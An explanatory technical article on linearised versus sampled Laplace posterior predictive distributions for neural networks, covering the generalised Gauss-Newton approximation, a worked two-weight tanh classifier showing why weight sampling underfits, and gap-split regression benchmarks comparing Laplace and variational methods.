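# Linearised posterior predictive distributions for neural networks: effects on uncertainty and overfitting

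## Two ways to turn a trained network into a distribution over predictions

A linearised posterior predictive distribution adds uncertainty to the predictions of an already trained neural network. Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network then returns one output per input, which does not show how much the prediction would change under other weights that fit the data about as well. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages predictions over it.

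This average has no exact formula for a neural network. One way to approximate it is to draw weights at random from the distribution and run the network once with each draw. The other is to replace the network, for the averaging only, with its first-order expansion in the weights around the trained solution. Even when both methods start from the same distribution over weights, they can differ greatly in how well they fit the data and how confident their predictions are. Overconfidence matters in practice because people may never question a wrong answer that comes with 95% confidence, whereas high reported uncertainty gives them a chance to step in, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

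### From training to a posterior

The vector $\theta$ contains all $P$ of the network's weights, and $f(x,\theta)$ is the network's output at input $x$. In regression, the output is the predicted value. In classification, it is a list of $C$ scores called logits, one per class, which the softmax function turns into class probabilities.

The likelihood $p(y \mid f(x,\theta))$ is the probability the model gives to the observed target $y$. It is usually a Gaussian centred on the output with noise variance $\sigma^2$ for regression, and the softmax probability of the correct class for classification. The prior is a distribution over weights before any data are observed. It is usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\delta$ for every weight, where $\delta$ is the prior precision, so a small $\delta$ permits large weights.

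The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate $\theta^*$ is the weight vector that maximises likelihood times prior, or equivalently minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid f(x_n,\theta)) + \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

This is ordinary training in other notation. The first term is squared error or cross-entropy, and the second is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. So a practitioner who has trained a network with weight decay already has, roughly, a MAP estimate. (Only roughly, because training normally stops before it reaches an exact minimum.)

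Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. The object of interest is the posterior predictive distribution, the distribution over outputs at a new input $x$ once the weights have been averaged out:

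$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid f(x,\theta))\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

This integral includes two sorts of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, which the likelihood represents and more data will not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the weights, which the posterior represents and which shrinks as data accumulate. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model.

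### The Laplace approximation

Both integrals above are over every weight in the network, so they may have millions of dimensions. The Laplace approximation avoids them by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian. It takes three steps.

First, expand $L$ to second order around $\theta^*$. The first-order term vanishes because $\theta^*$ is a minimum, so

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

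where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta^*$. Second, recall that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$. Third, notice that the exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Where the loss curves steeply, a small change in the weights would spoil the fit and the Gaussian is narrow. Where the loss is nearly flat the Gaussian is wide, and only the prior limits it.

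The same expansion gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood:

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid \theta^*) + \log p(\theta^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det H + \tfrac{P}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

This is useful for choosing $\delta$, which strongly affects the width of the Gaussian. One can pick the $\delta$ that maximises this expression, without needing a validation set, or the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

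The Hessian itself is awkward. By the chain rule it splits into three parts, as Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, set out:

$$H = \sum_n J(x_n)^{\top}\Lambda_n J(x_n) \;-\; \sum_n\sum_c r_{nc}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n,\theta^*) \;+\; \delta I.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the $C \times P$ matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at input $x$. $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the outputs. In regression it is $1/\sigma^2$ times the identity, and in classification it is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. The residual $r_n$ measures how far the prediction is from the target. In regression it is the error divided by $\sigma^2$.

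The middle part contains second derivatives of the network, which are expensive to compute and can make the whole matrix have negative eigenvalues. A Gaussian cannot have a negative variance. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) is what remains of the data's contribution after dropping that part:

$$G = \sum_n J(x_n)^{\top}\Lambda_n J(x_n), \qquad \Sigma = (G + \delta I)^{-1}.$$

The GGN uses only Jacobians and never has negative eigenvalues. Adding $\delta I$ makes the sum positive definite, so the covariance $\Sigma$ exists at any weight setting. This matters because exact MAP estimates are hard to reach in deep learning, as Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) note in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*.

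Dropping the middle part changes nothing in two cases. The first is when every residual is zero, but then the network predicts its training set perfectly, which Immer and colleagues regard as unrealistic and a sign of overfitting. The second is when the outputs are linear in the weights, and this case is the basis of an argument for linearising the predictions too.

For a network with ten million weights, $\Sigma$ has $10^{14}$ entries, so large networks need further approximations. The crudest keeps only the diagonal of the GGN. The most common compromise, KFAC, treats layers as independent and approximates each layer's block of the GGN by a Kronecker product of two small matrices.

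The Laplace approximation is also local, since it describes only the region around one solution. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a fixed model converges to a Gaussian as the amount of data grows, and Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, takes this as support for the method when datasets are large. That support is weak for a network with more weights than training examples, where the theorem's usual conditions fail. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles, which train several networks from different starting points and average their predictions, as the standard to beat.

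### The two predictives

Call the Gaussian $q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\theta^*, \Sigma)$. The sampled predictive pushes it through the original network:

$$p_{\text{sampled}}(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid f(x,\theta))\,q(\theta)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid f(x,\theta_s)), \quad \theta_s \sim q.$$

The linearised predictive keeps the same $q$ and the same likelihood, and changes the function in the middle:

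$$p_{\text{linearised}}(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta))\,q(\theta)\,d\theta, \quad f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta^*) + J(x)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

Immer and colleagues call the first the Bayesian neural network (BNN) predictive and the second the generalised linear model (GLM) predictive. They are also known as sampled Laplace and linearised Laplace.

In regression the second integral has a closed form. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, and adding independent Gaussian noise keeps it so:

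$$p_{\text{linearised}}(y \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(f(x,\theta^*),\; J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top} + \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The mean is the trained network's output. The variance is the noise variance plus a term that is large when the output at $x$ depends strongly on weights that the training data only loosely determine.

A toy model shows how the two predictives differ. Let $f(x,w) = w^2\tanh(x)$, with a single weight $w$, and suppose that training gives $w^* = 1$ and the Laplace approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The trained model predicts $\tanh(x)$. The average of $w^2$ under this Gaussian is $1 + 0.25$, so the sampled predictive has mean $1.25\tanh(x)$. If $\tanh(x)$ fits the training data exactly, the sampled mean differs from the targets by 25% of their value. The Jacobian at $w^*$ is $2\tanh(x)$, so the linearised model is $\tanh(x) + 2\tanh(x)(w-1)$, whose mean is still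 $\tanh(x)$. The variances are close, at $1.125\tanh^2(x)$ for sampling and $\tanh^2(x)$ for linearisation, so the two predictives differ mainly in their means.

Classification takes one more step. The logits now have a Gaussian distribution with mean $f(x,\theta^*)$ and covariance $J(x)\Sigma J(x)^{\top}$, but the average of a softmax over a Gaussian has no closed form. One option is Monte Carlo: draw logits from this small Gaussian, apply the softmax to each draw and average the probabilities. Another is the probit approximation. For two classes, with a single logit of mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ and the logistic function $s$, it reads

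$$p(y=1 \mid x) \approx s\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

A logit of 3 with no variance gives a probability of 95%. With a variance of 4 the formula gives 87%, and with a variance of 100 it gives 62%. The version for many classes divides each logit by a square-root term computed from that logit's variance, then applies the softmax. This ignores correlations between the logits.

Linearisation requires a Jacobian for each new input, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network per output. This is quick for ten classes but a real obstacle for a language model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Sampling needs only one forward pass per draw.

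### What linearisation can and cannot change

The word "linear" invites a misunderstanding. The function $f_{\text{lin}}$ is linear in the weights and still as nonlinear in the input as the network was, because both $f(x,\theta^*)$ and $J(x)$ are nonlinear functions of $x$. In the toy model, the linearised function is a curve in $x$ for every value of $w$. Nobody is fitting a straight line to the data. (One can also read the linearised model as a Gaussian process, a distribution directly over functions.)

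In regression, the closed-form predictive mean is the trained network's own prediction, and the method only adds error bars. If the network has fitted noise in the training set, the linearised mean therefore fits the same noise. Antorán Cabiscol considers the unchanged mean a large advantage, because other Bayesian methods often give up some fit in exchange for better uncertainty. That seems right for a well-trained network, but a badly overfitted one stays overfitted, with wider error bars. The mean is unchanged as long as the Gaussian stays centred where the network was expanded. Immer and colleagues also try a refinement that refits the linearised model, which generally moves the centre and therefore the mean.

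Classification is different because averaging happens after the logits pass through a nonlinear function, so it changes the probabilities even though the mean logits stay the same. With two classes, the average probability always moves towards one half without crossing it, so confidence falls but the predicted class stays the same. With three or more classes, the ranking can also change, because a class with a slightly lower mean logit and a much larger variance can have the highest average probability. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall slightly.

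### How to score a predictive distribution

Accuracy does not take confidence into account, so studies in this area rely on other measures. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over held-out examples, and lower is better. With two classes, a correct prediction made with 99% probability has a loss of 0.01, a wrong one made with 60% has a loss of 0.92, and a wrong one made with 99% has a loss of 4.6. A few confident errors can therefore dominate the average.

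In regression, NLL also gets worse when error bars are too wide. An error of 2 units gives an NLL of 2.92 if the predicted variance is 1, 2.11 if it is 4, and 3.24 if it is 100. So a method can improve NLL without changing the predicted mean.

Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The usual recipe sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and computes

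$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. If a classifier is right 75% of the time on inputs where its confidence is 90%, that bin contributes a gap of 0.15. ECE can mislead when read alone, because a useless classifier that always reports the overall frequency of each class scores close to zero.

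Out-of-distribution detection tests whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Immer and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when every class is equally probable. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input has higher entropy than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

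### Three different comparisons

Claims that linearisation "helps with fit" or "reduces overfitting" are easy to garble, because they can refer to three different comparisons.

The first comparison is between the linearised predictive and the sampled predictive from the same posterior. The documented problem with the sampled predictive is underfitting. Its averaged predictions fit even the training data worse than the trained network does, as in the toy model above. Linearisation removes this underfitting, so the gain is not a reduction in overfitting.

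Weber and colleagues demonstrate their software on a small network with 50 tanh units per layer, trained on noisy samples of a sine wave. They tuned the prior precision in four ways, two of which also tuned the noise. With the full curvature matrix, the linearised predictive had an NLL between 0.51 and 1.44 across the four methods, compared with 2.12 to 4.36 for the sampled predictive. With only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, this advantage disappeared, and sampling scored better under two of the four methods.

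Their table also provides an accidental check on noise in the scores. When only the last layer's weights are uncertain, a regression network is already linear in them, so the two predictives are mathematically identical. The reported scores still differ, for instance 0.48 against 0.55, which must be due to finite sampling or details of the tuning. The gap under the full matrix is many times larger. However, these results come from one toy problem, and the authors say they did not set out to evaluate the uncertainty thoroughly.

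The second comparison is between the linearised predictive and the plain trained network. Any gain here is a reduction in overconfidence, a common symptom of overfitting. In regression the gain can only come from the error bars, and in classification it comes from softer probabilities. A method can far outperform the sampled predictive in the first comparison and barely improve on the trained network, because a sampled predictive that no longer fits the training data is easy to beat.

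The third concerns how the linearised predictive itself behaves on training and held-out data. It can overfit too, meaning that a closer fit to the training set comes with worse held-out likelihood. An obvious reason to suspect this is that the method uses the same data twice, first to train the network whose Jacobians define the linear model and then to infer that model's weights. Antorán Cabiscol finds it "somewhat surprising" that reusing the data does not make the error bars too narrow, and suggests an intuitive explanation, without proof, that training never optimises the linear model's own marginal likelihood.

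### Early history

Linearised error bars are as old as the Laplace approximation for Bayesian neural networks. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) put error bars on a network's weights and outputs, and used the marginal likelihood, which he called the "evidence", to penalise models more flexible than the data warranted. According to Antorán Cabiscol, MacKay already used the modern method, linearising the network around the trained weights and replacing the Hessian with the GGN. MacKay linearised because the average over weights was otherwise intractable. On that view, linearisation is a compromise, and anyone with enough computing power should prefer to sample from the original network.

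Neil Lawrence reported in 2001 that sampling weights without linearising the network made Laplace predictions so poor that they did not give high probability even to the training targets. Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues had the same problem in 2018 when they applied the method to modern networks with KFAC, and they reduced it by adding hyperparameters that shrink the posterior's variance. Antorán Cabiscol reproduces the failure on a small regression problem, where running the network with weights sampled from the Gaussian gives a predictive band that does not fit the data, while the linearised network gives one that does with the same Gaussian. A satisfactory explanation of why the exact network predicts worse than its linear approximation came nearly thirty years after MacKay's paper.

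## A two-parameter classifier: why sampling the weights underfits

Immer and colleagues gave that explanation, and they illustrate it with a classifier that has only two weights, $w$ and $b$. With so few weights they could compute the true posterior, plot it next to the Gaussian and see which weight settings spoil the averaged prediction. The logit for class 1 is

$$f(x) = 5\tanh(wx + b).$$

The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and saturates (flattens) at both ends, so the logit stays between −5 and 5 and the probability of class 1 between 0.7% and 99.3%. The sign of $w$ determines which side of the step belongs to class 1, the size of $w$ determines how sharp the step is, and $b$ shifts the step sideways. The training set has six points: $x = -6, -4, -2$ in class 0 and $x = 2, 4, 6$ in class 1. These points are consistent with a step anywhere between −2 and 2, so both weights are uncertain.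 Each weight has a standard normal prior.

### Where the Gaussian and the true posterior part ways

Immer and colleagues sampled the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a ball rolling over the loss surface with random pushes, so that in the long run it visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The method assumes no particular shape for the posterior, but it takes a great deal of computation for large networks. The posterior, estimated from 100,000 samples, is symmetric in $b$ and skewed in $w$. It falls off gently towards large positive $w$ and drops abruptly near $w = 0$, because a clearly negative $w$ puts all six training points in the wrong class. Predictions averaged over this posterior are confident where there are data and uncertain around the step, as they should be.

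The Laplace approximation is symmetric around the MAP estimate, so it cannot match that drop. The paper shows that the Gaussian extends into negative $w$ but does not report what fraction lies there, which can be calculated from the data and priors. The MAP estimate is about $w = 0.41$, $b = 0$, and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.58 in $w$, so about 24% of its probability mass lies below $w = 0$. At $w = -0.41$, the true posterior density is nearly 200 billion times lower than at the MAP estimate, while the Gaussian density is only about three times lower.

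The Gaussian does not capture the drop because it uses only the curvature of the loss at one point, $w = 0.41$. There the network classifies all six points well and the tanh is close to saturation at most of them, so the curvature is small, even though the loss rises steeply a short distance away.

Every draw with a clearly negative $w$ gives a reversed classifier that confidently misclassifies the whole training set. The sampled predictive averages these draws with the good ones. The table gives the resulting probability of the correct class at the training inputs, again calculated from the paper's data and priors using the GGN covariance.

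| Training inputs | Trained network | Sampled predictive | Linearised predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = \pm 2$ | 97% | 71% | 79% |
| $x = \pm 4$ | 99% | 74% | 97% |
| $x = \pm 6$ | 99% | 75% | 99% |

On the training data, the average negative log-likelihood is 0.02 for the trained network, 0.31 for the sampled predictive and 0.09 for the linearised one. The sampled predictive barely improves with distance from the step, because a reversed classifier is just as wrong at $x = 6$ as at $x = 2$. Immer and colleagues found that the sampled predictions at $x = 3$ have two peaks, one near certainty for each class. The median of these predictions is still sensible, but the posterior predictive is by definition their mean, which the split between the peaks makes worse.

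The linearised predictive uses the same Gaussian, 24% of which lies below $w = 0$. For those draws, it uses the network's tangent at the MAP estimate instead of evaluating the network at a negative $w$. Immer and colleagues found that the linearised predictive closely resembles the true predictive and has a single peak at $x = 3$. Its predictions at $x = \pm 2$ are still softer than the trained network's, so some underfitting remains near the step, though far less than with sampling.

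Using a narrower Gaussian also reduces the underfitting but doesn't eliminate it. Of the sampled versions in the paper, the one Ritter and colleagues used, which artificially reduces the variance, underfits least. Results on a larger toy problem suggest that nonlinearity is the cause. On a two-dimensional dataset, with a network of two hidden layers of 50 tanh units, Immer and colleagues found the sampled predictive "completely washed out", and it got worse as they made the network deeper. The linearised predictive gave similar results at every depth.

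### Saturation can hide uncertainty too

An invented example with rounder numbers shows both the benefit and a danger of using the tangent. Suppose $b$ is fixed at 0, training gives $w = 1$, and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of draws have $w$ below zero.

At $x = 1$ the trained network's logit is 3.81, or a probability of 98%. The derivative with respect to $w$ is

$$5x\,\big(1-\tanh^2(wx)\big) = 2.10.$$

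At a draw of $w = -1$, two units below the MAP estimate, the network's logit is −3.81, which gives class 1 a probability of 2%. The linearised model's logit is $3.81 - 2 \times 2.10 = -0.39$, which gives 40%. Both predictions favour the other class, but the linearised model's is much less confident, so it lowers the average probability of class 1 much less.

At $x = 3$ the trained logit is 4.98 and the tanh is almost flat, with a derivative of only 0.15. The same draw gives a logit of −4.98 in the network but 4.68 in the linearised model, where the probability of class 1 is still 99%. The full linearised predictive gives class 1 a probability close to 1 at this input, while the sampled predictive gives it about 84%.

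Which of them is right depends on whether negative slopes are really possible. With the six training points of the original example they are not, so high confidence far from the step is justified. But the linearised predictive would be just as confident at $x = 3$ if the data had been too noisy to determine which way the step goes. It is confident there because the tangent is flat, which means only that small changes in $w$ hardly matter at this input, and gives no information about large ones. The linearised model therefore leaves out reversed classifiers whether or not they belong in the posterior.

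### The consistency argument

The example shows that linearising can help. Immer and colleagues also argue that it is correct, given how practitioners compute the covariance. Their argument relies on the split of the Hessian into two terms. The GGN keeps the Jacobian term and drops the network-curvature term, which contains the network's second derivatives.

Now apply the same split to the linearised network $f_{\text{lin}}$. Its derivatives with respect to the weights are

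$$\nabla_\theta f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = J(x), \qquad \nabla^2_\theta f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = 0.$$

The second derivative is zero everywhere, so the network-curvature term vanishes and the GGN is the exact Hessian of the data's contribution to the loss. At $\theta^*$ the two models also have the same outputs and the same Jacobians. It follows that they have the same residuals, the same $\Lambda_n$ and the same gradient, and if $\theta^*$ is a minimum of the original loss it is a minimum of the linearised loss too. A Laplace approximation of the linearised model therefore gives

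$$\mathcal{N}\big(\theta^*,\,(G+\delta I)^{-1}\big),$$

which is exactly the Gaussian that practitioners use for the original network.

In regression the connection is even tighter, because the linearised loss is exactly quadratic. The Gaussian is then the true posterior of the linearised model, with no approximation left. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, proved a version that covers other losses as well. They showed that the Gaussian is the exact posterior of a linear regression on altered targets,

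$$\tilde{y}_n = J(x_n)\,\theta^* + \Lambda_n^{-1} r_n, \qquad \tilde{y}_n = J(x_n)\,\theta + \varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Lambda_n^{-1}).$$

In ordinary regression, $\Lambda_n^{-1} r_n$ equals $y_n - f(x_n,\theta^*)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives $y_n = f_{\text{lin}}(x_n,\theta) + \varepsilon_n$, which is the linearised network fitted to the original data.

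Immer and colleagues conclude that the GGN should be treated as a change to the model, separate from the method used to approximate the posterior. Inference with the GGN gives a posterior over the weights of a linearised network. The linearised predictive uses those weights in that same network, whereas putting them into the original network mixes two models. On this view, the underfitting comes from that mismatch rather than from the Gaussian approximation itself.

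The GGN can change the model even when a classifier fits its training data well. Khan and colleagues give a good fit as the condition under which the GGN is accurate, since the residuals multiply the term that it drops. This argument holds for regression, where $\Lambda_n$ is fixed at $1/\sigma^2$ and the Jacobian term does not shrink with the residuals. It is much weaker for classification. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the residual has size $1-p$ and $\Lambda_n$ is $p(1-p)$. Both shrink together as $p$ approaches 1, so the dropped term need not become small relative to the Jacobian term. The tanh classifier gives the correct class a probability of at least 97% at every training point, yet along $w$ the Jacobian term contributes 1.98 to the curvature and the network-curvature term 1.48. Dropping the second term widens the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.58.

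Consistency also has a practical benefit, which follows from a little algebra. Take a regression problem with one output and let $j$ be the Jacobian at one training input. The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ contains the term $j^{\top}j/\sigma^2$ plus a positive definite remainder, and this implies

$$j\,\Sigma\,j^{\top} < \sigma^2.$$

So at a training input, uncertainty about the weights adds at most as much variance to the linearised predictive as the noise does. The mean is the trained network's prediction, so the linearised predictive cannot badly underfit the training set unless the trained network does. The sampled predictive can underfit badly even when the trained network fits well.

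The bound holds because the same Jacobians appear in the covariance and in the prediction. If one keeps only the diagonal of the GGN, the same argument gives a bound of only $P\sigma^2$, which is useless for a network with many weights. This may partly explain why the linearised predictive lost its advantage in the sine-wave test by Weber and colleagues when they used a diagonal curvature matrix. For two classes, the corresponding bound on the logit variance is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is loose when the network is confident. At $x = 2$ in the tanh example, the bound is about 32 and the actual variance is about 15, which is enough to lower the probability from 97% to 79%.

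### Where the argument stops

Consistency is a weaker property than accuracy. It requires only that the posterior and the predictive come from the same model, which may still predict badly. The bound above covers only training inputs. For any other input, the linearised network has to approximate the real one well, and the argument doesn't show that it does.

The consistency argument also does not establish whether to change the predictive to suit the Gaussian or replace the Gaussian with a posterior that suits the network. Both work in the tanh example, since the original network also predicts well when its weights are sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Linearisation takes less computation, and the alternative may be infeasible for a large network. That is a good practical reason to linearise, but it is separate from the consistency argument.

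However, mixing two models cannot be the whole cause of the underfitting. Immer and colleagues also computed a Laplace approximation for the tanh classifier with the full Hessian. The full Hessian keeps the network-curvature term, so it does not implicitly linearise the network, and the consistency argument therefore allows predictions with the original network. The sampled predictive still underfits. The Gaussian is narrower than with the GGN, but about 19% of its mass still lies below $w = 0$, where draws give reversed classifiers. The underfitting arises because the Gaussian reaches weights where the network behaves quite differently than at the MAP estimate, and the GGN makes this worse.

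Other papers explain the underfitting differently. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suggest that a Gaussian may fit the posterior's local shape poorly, which makes sampled predictions underconfident, and that linearisation mitigates this. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that the main problem is the damage to the predictive mean when local samples pass through a nonlinear network, rather than the Gaussian family's lack of flexibility. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, describes a misalignment between the shape of the Gaussian and the weight changes that don't change the network's function.

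For the tanh classifier, the first two accounts describe the same failure, but one attributes it to the Gaussian and the other to the network. The original network works with the true posterior, and the Gaussian works with the linearised network. Only the combination of the Gaussian and the original network fails, so asking which is at fault seems to be the same as asking which to replace.

In classification, consistency does not settle which model to predict with. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) separates the approximations into two steps. The GGN turns the neural network into a generalised linear model, which is linear in the weights but keeps the original likelihood. The Laplace approximation then turns that model into a linear regression with altered targets. The Gaussian is the exact posterior only for this regression,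 so strict consistency would favour predicting with it, but its outputs are not class probabilities. The linearised predictive uses the generalised linear model instead because it keeps the softmax. This choice is sensible, but it is a judgement about which model is useful.

Practice is looser still. When training stops short of an exact minimum, the linearised model's best weights differ from $\theta^*$. In regression they are

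$$\bar\theta = \theta^* - \Sigma\,\nabla L(\theta^*),$$

one further optimisation step from the point where training stopped. A fully consistent predictive would be centred on the linearised model's output at $\bar\theta$. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) openly departs from this and takes the trained network's output as the mean. People keep the original network's prediction because it is good, whether or not the linear model would have chosen it.

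Some later derivations avoid the charge of inconsistency by linearising the network before Bayesian inference instead of after it, so they use only one model throughout. In Antorán Cabiscol's derivation, the Laplace approximation is then necessary only if the likelihood or the prior is not Gaussian. This is cleaner, but it starts by assuming that the linear model is a good substitute for the network, which is still an open question.

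In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) ask, "why would an additional degree of approximation improve the posterior fit?" They knew of no theoretical justification and called the benefit of linearisation an open problem, three years after the consistency argument appeared at a conference. Their own explanation concerns networks with more weights than the data can determine, where many weight changes leave the training fit unchanged to first order. They write that sampled Laplace has been seen to underfit only in such overparameterised models. The tanh classifier looks like a counterexample. It has two weights and six training points, and the data constrain both weights to first order, yet the sampled predictive gives the correct class a probability of only 71% to 75% at the training inputs. Their explanation may hold for large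 networks, but it cannot account for this case, where a skewed posterior and a saturating function are enough to cause underfitting.

The same choice arises outside neural networks. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) studies kernel models that store their weights as a network of small tensors, which makes the output nonlinear in the tensor entries. The paper repeats the consistency argument to motivate a linearised predictive, then tests it experimentally against the sampled one. The experiment is needed because the argument gives a reason to try the linearised predictive, but only data can show whether it predicts better.

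## Regression with gaps: error bars between and beyond the data

The bound on the linearised predictive's variance does not apply away from the training inputs. Regression is a good setting for testing the error bars there, because any gain over the trained network has to come from them. The error bars should be narrow near the data and wide elsewhere, including in a gap between two groups of training points.

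### A test set from the middle of the data

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the usual regression benchmarks don't test predictions in such gaps. These benchmarks use small tabular datasets from the public UCI repository and pick test points at random, so most test points have training points all around them. Foong and colleagues built harder "gap splits" from the same datasets. They sorted the data by one input variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the two outer thirds. They repeated this for every input variable, which gave one split per variable. Researchers still use gap splits; *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), for example, applies them to eight UCI datasets.

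The networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units. Foong and colleagues compared both Laplace predictives with the plain trained network and with variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions $q$ over the weights and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In practice, this means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big),$$

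where the first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, so $q$ has no correlations between weights. The full-covariance version allows a correlation between every pair.

The table gives the paper's results for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units on four of the nine datasets. The paper reports log-likelihoods, but the table reverses their signs to give negative log-likelihood (NLL), so lower is better.

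| Dataset and split | Trained network | Mean-field | Full-covariance | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, ordinary | 2.85 | 2.86 | 2.88 | 3.41 | 2.83 |
| Power, gap | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 3.45 | 2.89 |
| Yacht, ordinary | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 3.75 | 1.01 |
| Yacht, gap | 2.63 | 1.77 | 2.46 | 3.95 | 1.33 |
| Energy, ordinary | 1.12 | 0.82 | 1.76 | 2.77 | 0.82 |
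| Energy, gap | 104.5 | 100.2 | 9.2 | 14.1 | 6.5 |
| Naval, ordinary | −5.48 | −5.79 | −3.37 | −3.19 | −6.40 |
| Naval, gap | 260.3 | 385.3 | −2.18 | −2.20 | 15.7 |

The gap makes almost no difference on power, perhaps because the held-out points are unusual in only one input. The trained network fails badly on energy and naval, making large errors with tiny error bars. Mean-field variational inference fails just as badly, even though it is a Bayesian method and does well on the ordinary splits. Linearised Laplace reduces the naval score from the trained network's 260 to 15.7. Nearly all of that gain probably comes from the error bars, although the two methods also chose their training lengths from different ranges.

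Foong and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace is the only method that does well on the ordinary splits and avoids failing catastrophically on the gap splits. That conclusion is generous, given the method's score of 15.7 on the naval gap splits. If its error bars were about right on the ordinary naval split, a score 22 units worse implies typical errors of about six predicted standard deviations in the gap, even if the error bars there were ten times wider. The case against mean-field inference also rests mainly on naval. On the gap splits of the datasets other than energy and naval, it scores about the same as linearised Laplace, and the energy scores vary so much from split to split that the difference there is not clear.

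Naval is also an exception to the usual advantage of linearised over sampled predictions. With one hidden layer, the linearised predictive beat the sampled one on the ordinary splits of all nine datasets, though by only 0.01 on one of them. On the naval gap split, the sampled predictive won easily, with a score of −2.20. Its score on the ordinary naval splits was poor and barely better than its gap score, so its error bars were probably wide enough everywhere for the gap not to matter. With two hidden layers the gap did matter, and the sampled predictive scored 52.0 there, compared with 20.8 for the linearised one.

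### Why independent weights give narrow error bars in a gap

Foong and colleagues also ran a one-dimensional test on two separate clusters of noisy points from a sine wave. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, again the reference for the true posterior, and linearised Laplace both gave error bars that widened between the clusters. With mean-field inference, the error bars were about as wide in the gap as at the data. All three methods used the same network and prior, so the mean-field approximation must explain the difference.

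The reason is that mean-field inference leaves out correlations between weights, and Foong and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which return their input $a$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, written $\phi(a) = \max(0,a)$. Suppose that only the output weights $W_i$ and the output bias $b$ are uncertain. If they are independent, their variances simply add up:

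$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[W_i]\,\phi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $a_i$ is a linear function of $x$, so each squared term is convex, and their sum is too. A convex function is never higher between two points than at the higher of the two, so the error bars in the gap cannot be wider than they are at the less certain cluster. Correlated weights add terms of the form $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(W_i,W_j)\,\phi(a_i)\phi(a_j)$. These can be negative, so they can cancel most of the variance at the data while leaving it in place in the gap.

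The proof holds the input weights fixed, which mean-field inference does not do in practice. But the variance was still convex when Foong and colleagues trained a ReLU network with independent distributions on all its weights. When they fixed the input weights and gave the output weights a correlated posterior, the error bars widened in the gap, even though fewer weights were uncertain.

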